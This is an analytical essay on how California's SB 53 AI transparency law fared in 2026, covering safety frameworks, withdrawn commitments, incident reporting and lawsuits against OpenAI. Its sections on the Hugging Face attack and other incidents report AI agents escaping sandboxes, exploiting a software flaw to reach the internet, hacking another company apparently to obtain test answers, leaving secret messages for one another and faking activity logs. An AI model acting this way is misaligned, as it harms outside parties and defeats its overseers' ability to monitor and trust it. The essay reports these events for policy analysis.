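Even if OpenAI read its safety framework correctly, its defence reveals a weakness in the law. On that reading, the duty depended on a model's long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure. The company had written the rule, interpreted it when it released the model and judged whether the model met the condition. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. If California's courts treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write them clearly, but no court has yet ruled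 on the point.

It is also unclear which document bound OpenAI in February. If the Preparedness Framework was its SB 53 framework, the company was legally required to follow it. If not, OpenAI seems to have had no SB 53 framework until May, which would have been a violation.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office is not known to have taken any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

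### Three releases without risk tiers

The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. In its May framework, OpenAI had committed to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model one of three risk tiers in each category, and each tier required particular safeguards.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI's next three major releases (a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September) came with no tiers. OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But the framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most urgent.

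OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

That does not account for the missing loss-of-control results. If OpenAI did not make the assessments, it departed from its framework. If it made them but left out the results, its transparency reports were incomplete, because a large developer must summarise its assessments and their results. If each release counts as one violation, a court could impose a penalty of at most $3 million.

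This complaint is stronger than the one in February because anyone can check it by comparing two public documents. It is also the clearest case so far of disclosure working as its advocates hoped, since a small nonprofit found the gap without inside access and OpenAI had to answer for it in the press. However, the complaint was possible only because OpenAI had specifically promised to assign risk tiers, so lawyers for other developers may well advise their clients to make vaguer promises.

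### Promises that companies can withdraw

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause its own development if its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what its competitors did. Critics of the company later cited the decision in a public statement, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

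The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain danger levels. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding in July.

SB 53 allows a company to change a promise in its frontier AI framework, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change. If the promise appears only in a separate voluntary policy, SB 53 does not require the company to do either. A company can easily have both kinds of document, as OpenAI does, and their contents can overlap.

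In 2025, Anthropic had warned legislators about companies withdrawing their commitments. SB 53 then imposed a legal duty on companies to follow their own policies, yet within two months Anthropic withdrew one of its most demanding commitments. Such a duty cannot prevent a withdrawal if the company may rewrite the policy.

Someone who values SB 53 only as a rule against fraud may see nothing wrong here. A company that announces a change deceives nobody, and customers who preferred the old promise can go elsewhere. A careful company may also have good reasons to drop a promise to pause even if its rivals don't, since pausing could let a less careful company take the lead. But people outside the market lose a protection without having any say, and SB 53 gives them only an explanation of the change.

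### The attack on Hugging Face

The reporting rule had its hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software.

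The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking. About 700 agents (copies of the models acting on their own) took part, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI admitted its role several days later.

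At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been physically injured, so it could not count as a harmful loss of control, and the damage was not known to approach $1 billion.

A model deceiving its developer is the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require an injury. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. KQED's report that the law excludes this sort of evaluation therefore describes the exclusion too broadly. The evaluation nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

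OpenAI might therefore have had to report the attack if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk includes large cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents hacking a company unprompted is some evidence of such a risk. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, but his office kept the same position afterwards and told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

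A report would not have told the public much anyway, because it would have been confidential. Most of what the public knows comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the two nonprofits, and OpenAI limited what the nonprofits could examine. The nonprofits looked only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded.

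### Other incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was not an isolated case. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The table compares the best-known incidents with SB 53's definition.

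| Incident | Known death or injury | Deception of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face, July | None | Yes, but the state did not consider the attack reportable |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, June | None | None known |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | None | None known |
| Unreleased OpenAI model escapes its sandbox and posts to GitHub, a code-sharing site; disclosed in July | None | None known |
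| Early version of Anthropic's Mythos escapes an isolated system, April | None | Unlikely to count, because a researcher had told it to escape |

On these facts, only the Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting the definition. Mission Local also reports that Anthropic and Meta models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if the breach had met SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, the law would have required OpenAI to report it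 to California, not to Australia.

The 15-day deadline also runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may report an incident late or never. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary, due from January 2027, could therefore list few or no incidents after a year in which one company lost control of its agents dozens of times. A low number would mislead readers who took it as a sign of safety.

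### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has pursued OpenAI mainly under laws other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and announced a subpoena around the start of October.

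On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The front page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. California is seeking civil penalties and a court order making OpenAI change how it works.

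The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies while assuring customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. Holtzclaw (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that OpenAI has publicly described stricter safeguards since the attack, including more isolated sandboxes and less internet access. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

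The lawsuit supports the free-market critics' argument that existing law was enough. The state is using a general law against deception and a nuisance claim that addresses harm to third parties, without relying on an AI-specific safety standard. If Bonta wins, he will show that ordinary law can punish a developer for misleading assurances about safety.

But the case also shows how little information a state has when it has to investigate after the fact. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A duty to report losses of control would have given him dates and details before the dispute began, but SB 53 imposed that duty only when an incident met its narrow definition.

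The suit could also help the state defend SB 53, because proof that a leading developer misdescribed its safeguards would be the kind of evidence of deception the Ninth Circuit looked for in the climate case.

Republican officials have used similar tools. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general opened an inquiry into the attack, according to Whitford's *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the coalition's aim as transparency and accountability. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the states also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the hack, and Alabama began its own investigation under consumer-protection law.

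These officials demanded information from an AI company and connected safety failures with consumer protection. That fits the fraud argument better than most of the legislative record does. However, they acted after an attack and under laws that apply to every business, so their demands do not show that they would support a permanent duty to publish.

### Whistleblowers

No employee is publicly known to have made a report under SB 53. This is only weak evidence that none has, because reports to the Attorney General or a manager may stay private.

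Many AI company employees spoke publicly in 2026. More than 1,000 signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over safety concerns. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that vetoing SB 1047 had delayed state AI policy by about two years.

None of them needed SB 53 to do this, and it would not have protected them if they had told a journalist what they knew. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) warned that late amendments left too few people eligible for protection. No employee is known to have tested the protection in court, so the public record of 2026 neither confirms nor refutes that warning.

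### Costs and the computing threshold

The critics who predicted heavy costs have little evidence for them so far. No developer is known to have published what it spends on complying with SB 53. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August, but it was describing the security work it did after its models escaped, which SB 53 does not prescribe.

Indirect evidence suggests that the law is cheap for the companies it covers. They can reuse their system cards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as little more than choosing a safety plan, following it and being honest about it. Companies still have to pay for lawyers' time and confidential filings, but no one has reported that SB 53 delayed a model or drove a developer out of California.

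The state has not yet published a review of the 10^26 threshold. The Department of Technology's recommendations are due starting in January 2027, and the Reason Foundation doubted that the legislature would act on them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which models exceed the law's threshold for training computation. Brookings wrote that no current model had reached it but listed several companies as covered, and OpenAI has acted as though the law applies to its models. The basic transparency report does not have to include the amount of computation used in training, so readers have to rely on estimates. Requiring that number would make the law's coverage much easier to check, and courts are most likely to let a state demand plain facts of this kind.

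### Pressure for a stricter law

Events so far have best supported the critics who called disclosure a first step. On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026), the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These requirements would go beyond disclosure to ex ante rules on how models are developed.

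Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but added that they might also be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

Supporters of the vetoed bill, SB 1047, felt vindicated. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and Calvin said its audits and duties might have helped prevent such incidents. Calvin's claim is plausible but hard to prove, because an annual audit might have missed an unknown software flaw. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the congressional Democrats who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

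In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* said SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and recommended that California improve outside evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has since joined OpenAI, so his future views on AI regulation will be weaker evidence of what independent free-market writers think.

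The incidents drove most of this pressure, and most of them became public without SB 53. Hugging Face would have announced the attack even if California had no disclosure law. The law led to an official answer that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, which gave supporters of stricter rules an obvious gap to point to.
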